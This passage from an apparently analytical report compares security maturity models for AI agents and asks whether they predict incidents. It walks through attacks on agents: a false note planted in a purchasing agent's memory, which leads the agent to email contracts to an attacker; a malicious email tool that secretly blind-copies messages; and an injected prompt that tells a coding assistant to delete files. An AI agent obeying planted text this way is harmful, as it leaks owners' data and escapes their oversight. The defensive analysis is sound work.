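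| Cloud Security Alliance | A company's programme for securing AI | Twelve categories, five levels | Quick self-assessment, then indicators with suggested evidence |
| AgentStripes | One released version of an agent | Eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes | Documentation, code and recorded runs, which it grades by strength |

SANS combines the three pillar scores into a weighted average and then applies two limits. The overall stage can't be more than one above the Govern pillar or more than one above the lowest pillar. The second limit makes the first redundant, because the lowest pillar is never higher than Govern.

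These limits stop a company from hiding a serious weakness behind a good average, but they can produce odd results. Suppose a company scores 4 for Protect and 4 for Govern, but only 1 for Utilize because its security team hardly uses AI. With the default weights of 35%, 35% and 30%, its average is 3.1, but the limits keep it at stage 2 or below. The same company could do well on the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, because the Alliance deliberately leaves out the security team's own use of AI. A board comparing the two results might think one assessor had made a mistake.

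The cap on undocumented claims is sensible, but its effect depends on who applies it. In SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026), respondents score themselves on 15 questions in about ten minutes and must apply the cap to their own answers. A document can also show that a practice exists without showing that it is adequate. To score 3 on agent identity, a company must give every agent a distinct identity, limited access and a documented human owner. The purchasing company could do all of that and still let its agent email anyone. Another question covers how rigorously a company tests its AI systems against attacks, but none covers how many of those attacks succeed.

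Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) criticises self-reported scores more broadly. It cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed visibility of their AI use, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using unapproved AI. An organisation can't score its agents reliably if it doesn't know which agents it has. For every claim, Cycode suggests naming a piece of evidence and a person who can produce it within one business day, and otherwise leaving the score blank. Cycode sells tools that produce such evidence, but the advice is good and a company can follow it without them.

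### AgentStripes and the reliability of a level

Naik and colleagues published AgentStripes in October 2026. They check 40 capabilities of a released agent, including whether it keeps its runs within limits, protects secrets and controls actions with real-world effects. Each capability gets a rating r from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A separate evidence credit e shows how the assessors know: 0.50 for documentation, usually 0.70 for code, 0.85 for the developer's recorded runs, and up to 1 for testing by others. A weight w, from 1 to 3, reflects how much harm a weakness could do. The score is

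S = 100 × Σ(w × r/3 × e) / Σw,

and every 12.5 points earn one stripe, up to seven.

Strangely, multiplying the rating by the credit gives a higher score to a strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation (3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50) than to an adequate one that assessors can see in the code (2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47). Naik and colleagues therefore also report ratings and evidence separately.

Three gates can keep an agent below the level that matches its score. An agent that fails a basic requirement, such as having a documented purpose, stays at 0 stripes. An agent with an inadequate safety capability stays at 1 stripe. To rise above 2 stripes, an agent has to show its safety behaviours in actual runs. The purchasing agent would probably stay at 1 stripe whatever its score, because it can send contracts to strangers without approval.

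Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 public repositories of agents written in Python. Three language-model judges rated each repository from a selection of its files, and fixed rules turned the ratings into a level. Nobody ran the agents during grading, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 remained undecided because the judges had not seen files they needed for a gate, although the missing material was in the repository in every case.

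A new panel then judged all 30 repositories from the same selections of files, and 27 levels stayed the same. Cohen's kappa was 0.79. Another comparison covered 22 repositories that two panels had judged, in most cases from different selections of files. Only 11 levels matched, and kappa was 0.09, which is close to chance.

The individual ratings were much steadier than the levels. Even in the comparison with changed evidence, the panels gave the same rating 84% of the time when both had rated a capability. But a file that only one panel saw could leave a gate undecided, and one undecided gate could change the level. The ranking of agents by score was also stable when capabilities that nobody could assess were left out, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

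This is a drawback of gates and minimum rules, including those in the SANS model. An average is more stable, because one missing answer moves it only slightly, but it lets a good logging system make up for a missing approval step. A gate prevents that, but it makes the whole result depend on a few judgements. I would still keep the gates for security, since attackers need only one weakness. I would also publish the profile next to the level so readers can see which judgement decided it.

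A repository's level also depends on the designers' choices. Naik and colleagues varied the weights, evidence credits and a few other settings at random 2,000 times, and no variation changed the final level of more than one repository. But when they relaxed the safety gate by one rating point, 13 of the 30 repositories changed level. They had set that threshold by judgement, without calibrating it against any record of harm. They also adopted the rule for missing evidence after seeing results under an earlier rule, which had put no repository at zero stripes. Under the new rule, nine have zero as their lower bound.

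These figures come from language models of one family reading selected code, so they can't be used to estimate how often two human assessors of a company would disagree. But human assessors also work from a selection of documents and interviews. One who reads the purchasing company's payment policy may think better of its controls than one who opens the mail tool's settings. If the company moves from stage 2 to stage 3 in a year, it can't tell whether its practices have improved unless both assessments drew on similar evidence. Any maturity score should therefore come with a list of what the assessors examined and what they could not check. AgentStripes reports a range for this reason.

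Naik and colleagues examined maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found that none reports how well assessors agree on a level. AgentStripes' developers did measure this agreement, which is partly why its reliability looks weak.

### Does higher maturity mean fewer incidents?

A maturity level could be perfectly repeatable and still not predict future attacks. Naik and colleagues say theirs should not be used to predict incidents, because they have no evidence that it can.

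The most impressive figures for agents come from a simulation. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) presents the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels and 12 domains. In 750 simulated runs across five business scenarios, organisations at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1. The modeller's assumptions determine how much good governance reduces incidents in a simulation, so the result shows what follows from those assumptions. The very small p-values are for differences between simulated groups and do not show whether real companies behave the same way.

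In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) object that such models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them. They propose their own five-level model and use published information to score 35 public agent deployments, all of which fall in the lowest level. That may accurately reflect the industry, but because every deployment has the same level, the scores can't show whether higher levels bring fewer incidents.

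Maturity models have a longer history in general cybersecurity, but their link to incidents is often an assumption there too. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for estimating how likely cyber incidents are, turns an organisation's compliance with security controls into a maturity index. It then treats a higher index as lowering the chance that an attack succeeds, on the reasoning that a mature organisation has paid more attention to security. This is plausible, but the method assumes it without testing it. As late as 2017, *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality* also found no work relating the quality costs of cybersecurity to the maturity of an organisation's risk management.

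Survey data on individual security measures comes closest to a test with real companies. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) examines whether the security measures Canadian businesses used were related to whether they reported cyber incidents. It found no statistically significant link for nine kinds of measure, including email, network, data and access security. Businesses with one or two cybersecurity employees were about 7 percentage points more likely to report an incident than those with none, but the statistical evidence was weak.

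The analysis shows how hard it is to find a protective effect by comparing companies at one point in time. Businesses may buy protection after an incident, larger targets may both spend more and suffer more attacks, and specialists notice incidents that others miss. The results therefore don't establish that security measures are useless or that hiring specialists attracts attacks. The analysis also isn't a direct test of maturity, because it covers whether a business has a measure, not how well the business runs it. It doesn't show whether better-protected businesses had smaller incidents.

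Detection is the most awkward problem for a study of maturity, because a higher maturity level includes better monitoring. After improving its monitoring, the purchasing company could report several incidents a year while losing less data than before. A study that counted reported incidents would wrongly conclude that maturity made security worse.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends pairing every maturity assessment with an independent measure of outcomes, on the grounds that a level that correlates with nothing observable describes an organisation's documentation and not its capability. One suitable outcome is the share of staged attacks that succeed, since testers know how many attacks they made whether or not the organisation noticed them. Testers can also record how much data they reached, which would show whether mature organisations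 have smaller incidents.

Naik and colleagues propose a test of this kind for single agents. They would attack agents that fail the safety gate and agents with similar scores that pass it, then compare how often the agents in each group break their rules. They set 10 percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter. They have not yet run the study.

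## Mapping attack techniques onto maturity criteria

The purchasing company has classified its attack and graded its own practices, and it now wants to connect the two results. A manager who asks which maturity level stops memory poisoning can't get a direct answer, because memory poisoning is something an attacker does, while a maturity level describes how well an organisation carries out a practice. To connect them, the company needs several mappings in sequence, each stating how the items of one framework relate to those of another.

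### From a technique to a level

The first step is to work out what a defender must achieve against the technique. For a false note in the agent's memory, one such aim is that nothing enters long-term memory unchecked. This is a control objective, which states a result without specifying the method. The second step is to find a practice that achieves the objective, such as holding back any note based on an outside document until an employee confirms it. The company can assign a maturity level only after it has identified a practice. The level depends on whether staff do it occasionally, follow a written rule, or have software enforce the rule and review the results every month.

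A technique usually calls for several objectives, one objective can help against several techniques, and the company may carry out one practice well and another badly. Memory poisoning therefore maps to a set of maturity levels, one for each relevant practice.

An attack's sophistication is a poor basis for assigning it to a maturity level, because the effort an attack takes does little to predict the effort needed to stop it. Hiding a malicious instruction in a delivery schedule takes almost no effort, yet defenders still have no complete remedy. A malicious software package can take months to prepare and still fail against a company that lets its agent use only five approved tools.

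### What "related to" leaves out

In NIST's guidance on mappings, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) observe that many existing mappings link two items without stating how they are related. A reader can't tell whether the items are equivalent, whether one is a component or prerequisite of the other, or whether they merely overlap. The guidance defines several relations that make this clear. The list below gives the four most useful here, with invented examples.

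| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The two items have the same meaning, perhaps in different words | "Check every note before storing it" and "validate all writes to memory" |
| Part of | One item contains everything in the other, and more | Checking notes is part of protecting all the agent's data |
| Overlapping | The items share some content, and each has something the other lacks | A rule about emails to outsiders and a rule about confidential contracts |
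| Supports | Achieving one item helps to achieve the other | Recording where each note came from helps staff to find false ones |

The first three relations come from set theory. For each, the guidance requires the mapper to give a reason, stating whether the comparison concerns the wording, the meaning or the results of carrying out the two items. The basis of comparison can change which relation applies. For example, one NIST framework has a requirement about "authorized devices, users, and processes", and another has the same requirement with "individuals" instead of "users". The two overlap in wording but may be equal in meaning.

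"Supports" can also be qualified to show whether the supporting item is one way to achieve the other, a necessary part of it, or a prerequisite for it. For the purchasing company, scanning attachments for hidden text is one way to reduce injection. Recording the source of each note is a prerequisite for deleting every note from a particular supplier.

Suppose the company already checks notes before storing them, and a maturity model requires it to protect all the agent's data. If the check is mapped as "part of" the requirement, the company knows it has more to do, whereas "equal" would mean the work is finished. The label "related to" doesn't distinguish between these cases, and someone filling in a spreadsheet will probably tick off the requirement. Anyone can remove the relation types from a mapping later, but recovering them means reading both documents again.

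Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2025) gives a good example of a typed relation. It compares the first governance item in NIST's AI risk framework with a control on publishing security documentation, and records that their results overlap. The NIST item also requires the organisation to implement its policies effectively, so a company can see from the mapping that complete documentation meets only part of the requirement.

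Missing relationship types cause more errors when mappings are chained. If A is part of B and B is part of C, then A is part of C, but if A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, A and C may have nothing in common. "Supports" isn't safe to chain either, and Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. At the purchasing company, logging supports investigations and investigations support better email rules, but logging would not have stopped the contracts from leaving the company.

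None of the guidance's predefined styles fits the first link in the chain, from an attack to a control. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures, but they allow mappers to create a custom style. A sensible custom style would record whether the control prevents the technique, detects it or limits the harm. Checking notes before storage and searching for false notes afterwards both address memory poisoning, but only the check before storage can keep a false note out.

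Under the guidance, mappers should also write down who will use the mapping, why, which kinds of items it links, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it is. They should record the strongest direct relations and leave out tenuous ones. This advice is important for attacks on agents because nearly every control has some remote connection with nearly every technique.

### How AI-ZTMM gets from threats to levels

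AI-ZTMM provides the most complete mapping from threats to maturity levels. Mok, Jo and Lee published it in August 2026 in *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments*. It keeps the five pillars and four levels of CISA's zero trust model, which concentrates on whether someone may have access to a resource, and adds checks on what an agent does after it has access.

The mapping starts with OWASP's Top 10 for agents. The researchers collected controls from 23 academic publications and seven official documents, then merged those that had the same meaning. They kept only controls that were specific to agents or had to work differently for them, which left 31 requirements. They then turned the requirements into 41 "Functions", areas of practice that an organisation can grade.

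Of these Functions, 32 extend something in CISA's model and nine are new. Eight of the nine fall under either the data pillar or the applications and agent actions pillar. Fifteen Functions apply three general capabilities (visibility, automation and governance) to each of the five pillars, and the other 26 each belong to a single pillar. An assessment produces a profile with a level for each pillar, and the model doesn't combine the levels into one score.

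One person extracted the requirements and assigned them to pillars, following a codebook with rules for borderline cases. Eleven security experts then reviewed the results in six monthly sessions of about two hours, from January to June 2026. Five worked for quasi-governmental agencies, three for universities, two for government-funded research institutes and one for an AI security company. The experts discussed each version without voting or giving numerical ratings, and the researchers adopted the points of general agreement.

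The sessions probably caught mistakes that a single coder would miss, but they don't show whether another coder would have reached the same 31 requirements. Truong-Le and colleagues' two coders often disagreed about what counts as one attack, and deciding what counts as one control may be no easier.

Mok and colleagues also checked that every threat and every requirement leads to at least one Function, and that every Function leads back to a threat. The check succeeded, but they had derived the requirements from the threats and the Functions from the requirements, so it could have failed only if they had lost track of something. It does not test whether the links are correct.

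The alignment with OWASP's longer list of threats shows how this can happen. If we match the lists by name, resource overload, untraceable actions and human attacks on multi-agent systems have no Top 10 entry of their own. But the table that Mok and colleagues reproduce as OWASP's official correspondence places all three under Top 10 entries, with resource overload under both tool misuse and memory poisoning. The name matching and the table can both be right, because a link with no stated type may mean "is the same as" or only "can contribute to". The table also omits identity spoofing, which should be close to identity and privilege abuse.

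### Following the false note down the chain

Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) maps to six requirements. The table lists the Functions for each requirement and applies them to the purchasing agent. The last column is an interpretation of the Functions' definitions.

| Requirement | Function | What it could do about the false note |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of memory write content | Memory integrity protection | Inspect the note before the agent stores it |
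| Memory provenance and trust management | Memory provenance and trust management | Record that the note came from a supplier's file, and let it expire if nobody verifies it |
| Context integrity and information flow tracking | Data asset management; context trust boundary isolation | Show where contract data goes; require verification before the supplier's text can influence the agent |
| Context-aware data access control | Context-aware data access | Perhaps withhold the payment records, but not the contracts, which the task required |
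| Prevention of reinjection of self-generated outputs | Output re-ingestion control | Stop the agent from treating its own unverified note as trusted |
| Emergency invalidation and isolation response | The automation Function in each of the five pillars | Remove the note after someone or something has noticed it |

That makes eleven Functions, and the company could be at a different level for each. The second row is particularly relevant to this attack because, if unverified notes had expired after two weeks, the note about the false auditor would have been gone from the agent's memory a week before the contract renewals.

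No control in the table checks an outgoing email before it is sent. AI-ZTMM does have suitable Functions. One limits which outside destinations an agent may contact, and another requires human approval for high-risk actions, under rules for rating an action's risk. But the requirements behind these Functions link to goal hijack, tool misuse, communication between agents and human trust, not memory poisoning, so an analyst who follows only the memory branch will miss them. Starting from every entry the attack fits avoids the problem. This attack also fits goal hijack and tool misuse, which both lead to the approval Function.

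Each Function has its own criteria for the four levels. These criteria build on general definitions, which the middle column summarises. The right-hand column gives an example for the purchasing agent's memory and is not part of the model.

| Level | General definition | The purchasing agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | "No separate control framework exists for agents"; they use shared service accounts | The agent stores notes under a shared account, and nobody can tell what led to an entry |
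| Initial | Agents have their own identifiers, and the organisation keeps lists of permitted major tools | The log shows that the agent wrote the note, using a tool it is allowed to use |
| Advanced | "Agent actions are dynamically controlled based on policy" | Software holds back notes based on suppliers' files until an employee confirms them |
| Optimal | "Trust-based controls are applied across the entire agent lifecycle", with continuous improvement | Unconfirmed notes expire, and staff revise the rules when they find a false one |

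On this reading, moving from Traditional to Initial would help the company investigate the leak but would not prevent it, because the attack used only permitted tools. The Advanced level could have stopped it, but the employee who confirms the notes might well have believed a plausible note about an auditor.

The criteria also use terms that are open to interpretation, such as "real time". Each organisation has to set its own threshold, because a suitable delay for an industrial control system is very different from one for office software. This is reasonable for self-assessment, but it makes levels hard to compare between companies, as with NIST's tiers.

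### The test on 38 attack cases

To see whether the model is relevant to documented attacks, Mok and colleagues compared it with the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS. Of the 63 cases published by 30 June 2026, they kept 38 in which an attacker targeted or abused a language model, another generative model or an agent. They left out cases about older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers.

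The 38 cases contain 326 attack stages. The researchers excluded 81 preparation stages, which take place outside the victim's organisation, and 34 that describe the resulting damage instead of a separate action, leaving 211. Two coders independently compared each remaining stage with CISA's model and with AI-ZTMM. They counted a stage as addressed if at least one Function directly targeted the attack's mechanism, and as partially addressed if a Function only restricted a precondition or channel specific to that stage. They did not count general controls that would apply unchanged to any system.

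| Comparison | Stages | Addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's model alone | 211 | 78 (37.0%) | 7 (3.3%) | 126 (59.7%) |
| AI-ZTMM, on the stages CISA's model does not address | 126 | 95 (75.4%) | 5 (4.0%) | 26 (20.6%) |
| Both models together | 211 | 178 (84.4%) | 7 (3.3%) | 26 (12.3%) |

CISA's model only partially addresses seven stages, so the 84.4% cannot be reconstructed by treating every stage the model doesn't miss as fully addressed. That method gives 85.3%, which is the 40.3% of stages not missed plus 75.4% of the 59.7% missed (45.0%).

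The correct sum adds the 78 stages that CISA's model addresses to the 95 that it omits but AI-ZTMM addresses, which gives 173. The combined total is 178, so AI-ZTMM must fully address five of the seven stages that CISA's model addresses only partially. The other two, plus the five partial stages in the second row, make up the seven in the last row.

The stages that CISA's model missed mostly involve prompts and agents' actions, as one would expect of a 2023 model for enterprise systems in general. The most frequent were prompt injection (25 stages) and the use of an agent's tools (15). AI-ZTMM addresses 136 of the 211 stages (64.5%) and leaves 66 entirely unaddressed. CISA's model at least partially addresses 40 of those 66. These are mainly conventional matters, such as stolen accounts and compromised computers, which AI-ZTMM deliberately leaves to CISA's model, so a company that adopted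 only AI-ZTMM would lose this coverage.

#### How much weight the figures can bear

Before settling their differences, the two coders agreed on 89.6% of stages for CISA's model and 84.4% for AI-ZTMM. The second figure is a different measure from the combined coverage, which happens to be the same percentage. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "addressed" and "not addressed" more than one between neighbouring grades, was 0.852 for CISA's model and 0.660 for AI-ZTMM. The coders therefore found it harder to judge the new model, on which the main result depends. They initially disagreed about 33 of its 211 stages, enough to move the coverage by several percentage points.

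The 211 stages also repeat a small number of techniques, so one judgement can affect many stages. AI-ZTMM has a Function for blocking prompt injection before it affects an agent's actions. The Function directly targets the mechanism and meets the coding rule, although nobody knows how to block injection completely. If the coders counted all 25 injection stages in the gap as addressed, that one Function accounts for more than a quarter of the 95. Counting them as partially addressed would reduce the 75.4% to about 56%.

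Mok and colleagues argue that their test avoids circularity because they did not use ATLAS to build the model. This is fair, since a test on the OWASP entries they started from would have been worthless. But the test's independence is limited because OWASP and MITRE describe many of the same attacks, researchers cite the same incidents, and most of those attacks were public knowledge when they developed the model in the first half of 2026. Cases published after June would make a stricter test.

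According to Mok and colleagues, an addressed stage means only that a relevant criterion exists, not that anyone has implemented the control or that it would prevent the attack. No organisation had used the model when they published it, and they have no evidence that a higher level leads to fewer or less severe incidents.

### Mappings that stop before the levels

Many mappings link attack techniques to security controls but not to maturity criteria. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework, connects ATLAS to NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue from which US federal agencies generally select their security controls. It divides an AI system into environment, platform, models and data, and lists the relevant controls for each combination of threat and element. It identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and includes questions that assessors can ask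 system owners.

This is more directly usable than a maturity model for someone who has to write a security plan soon. Unlike a coverage percentage, the framework also has a column for describing residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has applied the controls. For sensitive information disclosure, for example, the column includes a warning that a complex system may have unidentified leaks and will need some continuous monitoring.

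The relations in SAFE-AI are loose, however. For example, the row on configuration errors lists Active Scanning as its related ATLAS technique because scanning is a way to look for such weaknesses. The controls in that row, such as managing changes to a system, won't prevent scanning, although they may leave less for an attacker to find. Active Scanning's appearance in the table therefore doesn't mean that the controls cover it.

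The framework also predates MITRE's first large set of agent techniques by about half a year. Its copy of the ATLAS matrix includes prompt injection but omits two of the main techniques in the purchasing attack, AI Agent Context Poisoning and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The data poisoning row comes close to covering the false note, but it refers to an ATLAS technique about training data.

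*Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) maps attacks at a coarser level, using ATLAS tactics rather than techniques. Its framework, MAAIS, has seven security layers, which cover infrastructure, data, models, agent execution, accountability, access and monitoring. The paper assigns each of 12 tactics to at least one layer.

This result is hard to avoid, because a tactic such as Persistence covers so many different techniques that a broad framework will nearly always include some defense against it. The selection also leaves out AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, two tactics that are in ATLAS but not in ATT&CK.

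Arora and Hastings's framework contains most of the controls the company needed against the purchasing attack, but a company following its coarse mapping would look in other layers. A false note that influences later sessions is a form of persistence, which they map to the execution and infrastructure layers. Controls on the origin and integrity of stored data, however, belong to the data layer, which the Persistence row doesn't mention. Likewise, they map Exfiltration to data and infrastructure, while controls on an agent's tools are under execution and human oversight is under accountability.

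Arora and Hastings call this exercise preliminary but conclude that it helps confirm that the design "effectively addresses" attackers' tactics. The table can't support that conclusion, because nobody built the controls or attacked them.

Neither framework assigns an organisation a maturity level. An organisation could add levels by grading how well it carries out each control, but it would have to write the criteria itself, and its results would not be comparable with anyone else's.

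The choice of unit also explains why coverage figures from different projects can't be compared. In MAAIS, all 12 tactics have a layer. AI-ZTMM and CISA's model together address 84.4% of attack stages. OWASP's agentic security work supplied the threats that AI-ZTMM covers completely by design, but it scores only 65.3% on Nguyen and colleagues' threat list, which is longer and scored on a different scale. The denominator matters within one project too. The 178 stages that AI-ZTMM and CISA's model address together would be 55% of all 326 stages, which include preparation and damage. Leaving out stages that a victim can't influence is the better choice, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone that they were left out.

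### From coverage to protection

A vendor or security manager might present the 84.4% as evidence that a company using both models has protection against most attacks. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The attacks in the test resemble those the company will face.
2. Each matching entry in the framework really bears on the attack stage.
3. The company carries out the practice, and does so for the agent in question.
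4. The practice works, even against an attacker who adapts to it.
5. Stopping the covered stages stops the attack.

The first premise is uncertain, like any inference from public incident records. The 38 cases are attacks that someone noticed, investigated and published. Some were demonstrations, and some targeted systems that are not agents.

For the second, the coders' agreement gives some support, but a plausible match can fail on the details. In the postmark-mcp case, a malicious email tool secretly blind-copied every message to the attacker. Mok and colleagues match this stage with two Functions, one of which blocks connections to unauthorised destinations. But the tool used a legitimate email service, so a filter that checked only network destinations would presumably have allowed the connection. To stop the copies, the company would have had to check each message's recipients. The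 researchers also recommend monitoring for unusual recipients, but a company could satisfy the words "egress control" and still miss the attack.

The argument fails outright at its third premise. The 84.4% coverage figure describes two documents and is the same for every company. A company at the Traditional level in all five pillars has the same coverage as one at the Optimal level, so coverage can't measure either company's protection.

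Even if a company carries out the practice, the fourth premise still has to hold. Truong-Le and colleagues collected pairs of safeguards and attacks, and for most pairs nobody had tested whether the safeguard works. How a company sets up a control also matters. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval systems that carry out a request automatically if no one responds in time. If an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday and the time limit is two hours, the system will carry it out before anyone reviews it on Monday, even though the company has a human approval process.

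This premise matters because the same coverage can give very different protection. Suppose an attack needs five stages and a company has controls for four of them, so its coverage is 80%. If each control independently stops one attempt in ten, the attack succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each stops half of all attempts, the probability falls to 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Real controls are rarely independent, however. A note that convinces the agent that an address belongs to an auditor might also convince the employee who approves the email.

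The fifth premise can fail in either direction. A defender sometimes needs only one control to work, so low coverage doesn't prove that a company is exposed. If an employee had checked the recipient of the outgoing email, the purchasing company could have kept its contracts even with no protection for the agent's memory. But an attacker who runs into a check on email may send the records out through a shared folder instead.

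In July 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into Amazon's coding assistant for a popular code editor, instructing it to delete users' files and cloud resources. The assistant had about 960,000 installations, but a syntax error prevented the deletions. Mok and colleagues map every stage of this attack to a relevant entry in at least one of the two models.

### What coverage is still good for

If a maturity model has no criterion for an agent's memory, no assessor using it will ask about memory, and a high maturity level does not measure that risk. A missing entry is therefore good evidence of a gap in the assessment, although having an entry is only weak evidence that a company is protected. Coverage can help a company choose a framework and decide which second one to add. For example, CISA's model handles 40 stages that AI-ZTMM does not, which is a sound reason to use the two together.

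Not every gap needs a new criterion. Of the 26 stages that neither maturity model addresses, 11 consist of ordinary interaction with public AI products or interfaces, and six consist of observing how an AI model responds. An organisation can hardly forbid people to use a service it offers to the public. Two other stages concern poisoned training data, which is mostly the responsibility of whoever trains the AI model.

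Coverage also goes out of date, so a mapping should name the ATLAS release it is based on and be checked against new techniques from time to time. SAFE-AI already needs to be revised for agents.

The most practical use of a mapping is to plan tests. The purchasing company can give each technique in the attack a row that lists the Function that should counter it, whether that Function prevents, detects or limits the attack, and the company's current level. It can then add the date and result of the last staged attack. The row for the outgoing email would list destination control and human approval as preventive measures, both at the Traditional level, and leave the test result blank.

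## How much maturity each kind of agent requires

The purchasing company's test plan records its current level for each control, but not whether that level is high enough, which depends on the agent. A company's attained maturity is the level at which it actually carries out its practices. The required maturity for a deployment is the lowest level at which running a particular agent, with its tools and data, is an acceptable risk.

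Naming an owner for every AI system and reviewing the logs once a month may be enough for a vendor's assistant that drafts text for an employee to read. Relying on the same controls would be reckless for agents that place small orders directly with suppliers' agents, because a month of bad orders could go through before anyone checked the logs.

Required maturity can jump in an afternoon when a developer gives an agent a new tool. A company can then fall short even if its practices haven't declined, because attained maturity usually rises slowly, as the company hires people and builds software.

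### OWASP's tiers and levels

OWASP published its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in June, in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. The model plots the kind of agent against the maturity of governance. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, told a conference that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them.

Published accounts differ on how many tiers the model has. Infosecurity Magazine lists six adoption tiers, AT0 to AT5, but says the axis extends to multi-agent and federated systems, so the scale evidently continues past AT5. The last column below is an interpretation that matches each tier's definition with the entries in OWASP's Top 10 for agents that seem most pressing at that tier.

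| Tier | Definition | Most pressing risks |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 Shadow AI | Staff adopt AI tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval | Any, depending on the tool |
| AT1 Vendor-embedded assistant | The vendor controls the assistant fully, and the organisation only uses it | Goal hijack (ASI01), misplaced human trust (ASI09) |
| AT2 Platform-integrated | An AI platform works with the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code | Goal hijack (ASI01), poisoned context (ASI06) |
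| AT3 Citizen-developer agent | Staff configure prompts and workflows without writing code, and the agent acts on real company data | Tool misuse (ASI02), excessive privileges (ASI03) |
| AT4 Code-executing agent | The agent writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges | Unexpected code execution (ASI05), supply chain (ASI04) |
| AT5 Custom in-house agent | The organisation builds the agent and controls its identity, tools and boundaries | Whatever the design allows, often ASI02, ASI03 and ASI06 |
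| Beyond AT5 | Several agents work together, in federated systems across organisational boundaries | Insecure communication (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08) |

The governance axis has five levels. Infosecurity Magazine defines Levels 0 to 3 and mentions "adaptive automated enforcement" as the top of the scale. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report* lists a Level 4 that fits this description.

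| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 0 Unaware and ad hoc | It doesn't recognise that agents bring distinct risks. Logging is minimal and oversight informal. |
| 1 Experimentation without guardrails | It runs pilots under generic AI policies, with occasional attack exercises. Nobody has defined how far an agent may act alone or when it must escalate, and accountability is diffuse. |
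| 2 Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop | It has formal policies, a named owner, established logs and an inventory of AI components. A human must take part in high-impact decisions. Monitoring is periodic. |
| 3 Integrated, continuous oversight | It treats agents as critical infrastructure and grades workflows by risk. Live dashboards show unusual behaviour, staff can pause an agent's autonomy, and software enforces the policies. |
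| 4 Adaptive governance | It continuously adjusts its controls as agents, threats and regulations change. |

VPN Central calls Level 1 "initial awareness" and Level 2 "managed governance", names that sound more reassuring than those in the table. Anyone who reports a level should include its definition.

Each combination of tier and level has a colour. In a green cell, governance matches the deployment. In a yellow cell, the security and governance teams may not see everything the agents do. In a red cell, the organisation lacks the governance its deployment needs, and Fogel advises against operating there.

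The tiers would fail some of Howard and Longstaff's tests for a taxonomy. AT0 is based on what the organisation knows, AT4 on what the agent can do, and AT5 on who built it, so a custom agent that runs code fits both AT4 and AT5. The order also isn't a reliable ranking of danger, since an in-house agent that only reads public price lists is much safer than a coding agent with administrator rights. A cautious team would note every tier that fits an agent and apply the strictest of their requirements.

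### Placing the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent would belong in AT5 if the company's own developers built it, but in AT3 if a purchasing clerk assembled it on a low-code platform, even though it would have the same access to contracts.

Its governance is harder to place, but Level 1 fits better than Level 2. A finance employee must approve every payment, as Level 2 requires for high-impact decisions, but this rule covers only one of the agent's dangerous actions. Nobody set limits on outgoing email or on what the agent may store in memory, and the absence of such limits is characteristic of Level 1.

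AT5 with Level 1 should count as red. No vendor sets boundaries for a custom agent, so it has only the limits that the company sets. Level 2 could have prevented the leak if the company's policy had treated an email full of contracts as a high-impact decision. A company that thought only of money when writing its policy could have met the wording of Level 2 and still lost the records. Periodic monitoring would have helped little, since the agent leaked the records in a single email.

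With human approval for outgoing email, Level 2 seems adequate for this agent. That changes if the company connects it to an outside MCP server, such as one a freight firm runs to supply live delivery dates. The agent's job and the staff's procedures stay the same, but the company no longer controls all of the agent's tools, which is part of the definition of AT5.

An outside tool can pass a review at installation and turn malicious in a later version, as postmark-mcp did. MCP software also has unintentional flaws. Help Net Security cites CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in widely used MCP infrastructure that let attackers run code remotely and was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Even a server that isn't malicious can pass on hostile text that someone else entered in a delivery record.

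Under periodic monitoring, a server that turns malicious the day after a review has until the next review to do damage. The required level therefore rises to Level 3, where the company watches the agent's behaviour continuously and can pause it. If the freight firm later replaces the server with its own agent, the deployment becomes federated. The purchasing company would then depend partly on the freight firm's governance, which it can't strengthen by improving its own.

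The company could also avoid the increase by running a reviewed copy of the server's software on its own machines and updating it only after another review. It would still need the freight firm's data, but the firm could no longer change the tool without the company's consent.

### More governance or fewer permissions

For a red cell, OWASP suggests that the organisation either invest in controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until existing controls suffice.

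Fogel argues that stronger versions of traditional security measures are not enough, because agents act at machine speed. The organisation needs live baselines of normal behaviour, ways to contain an agent in real time, short-lived credentials, cryptographic proof of which agent took each action, and an incident process that the safety and security teams share. These requirements are demanding for a company with one purchasing agent and a small IT department.

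Help Net Security describes a simple rule from Meta for cutting permissions, the "Agents Rule of Two". It builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that works without human approval may have any two of these, but an agent with all three must have a human in the loop.

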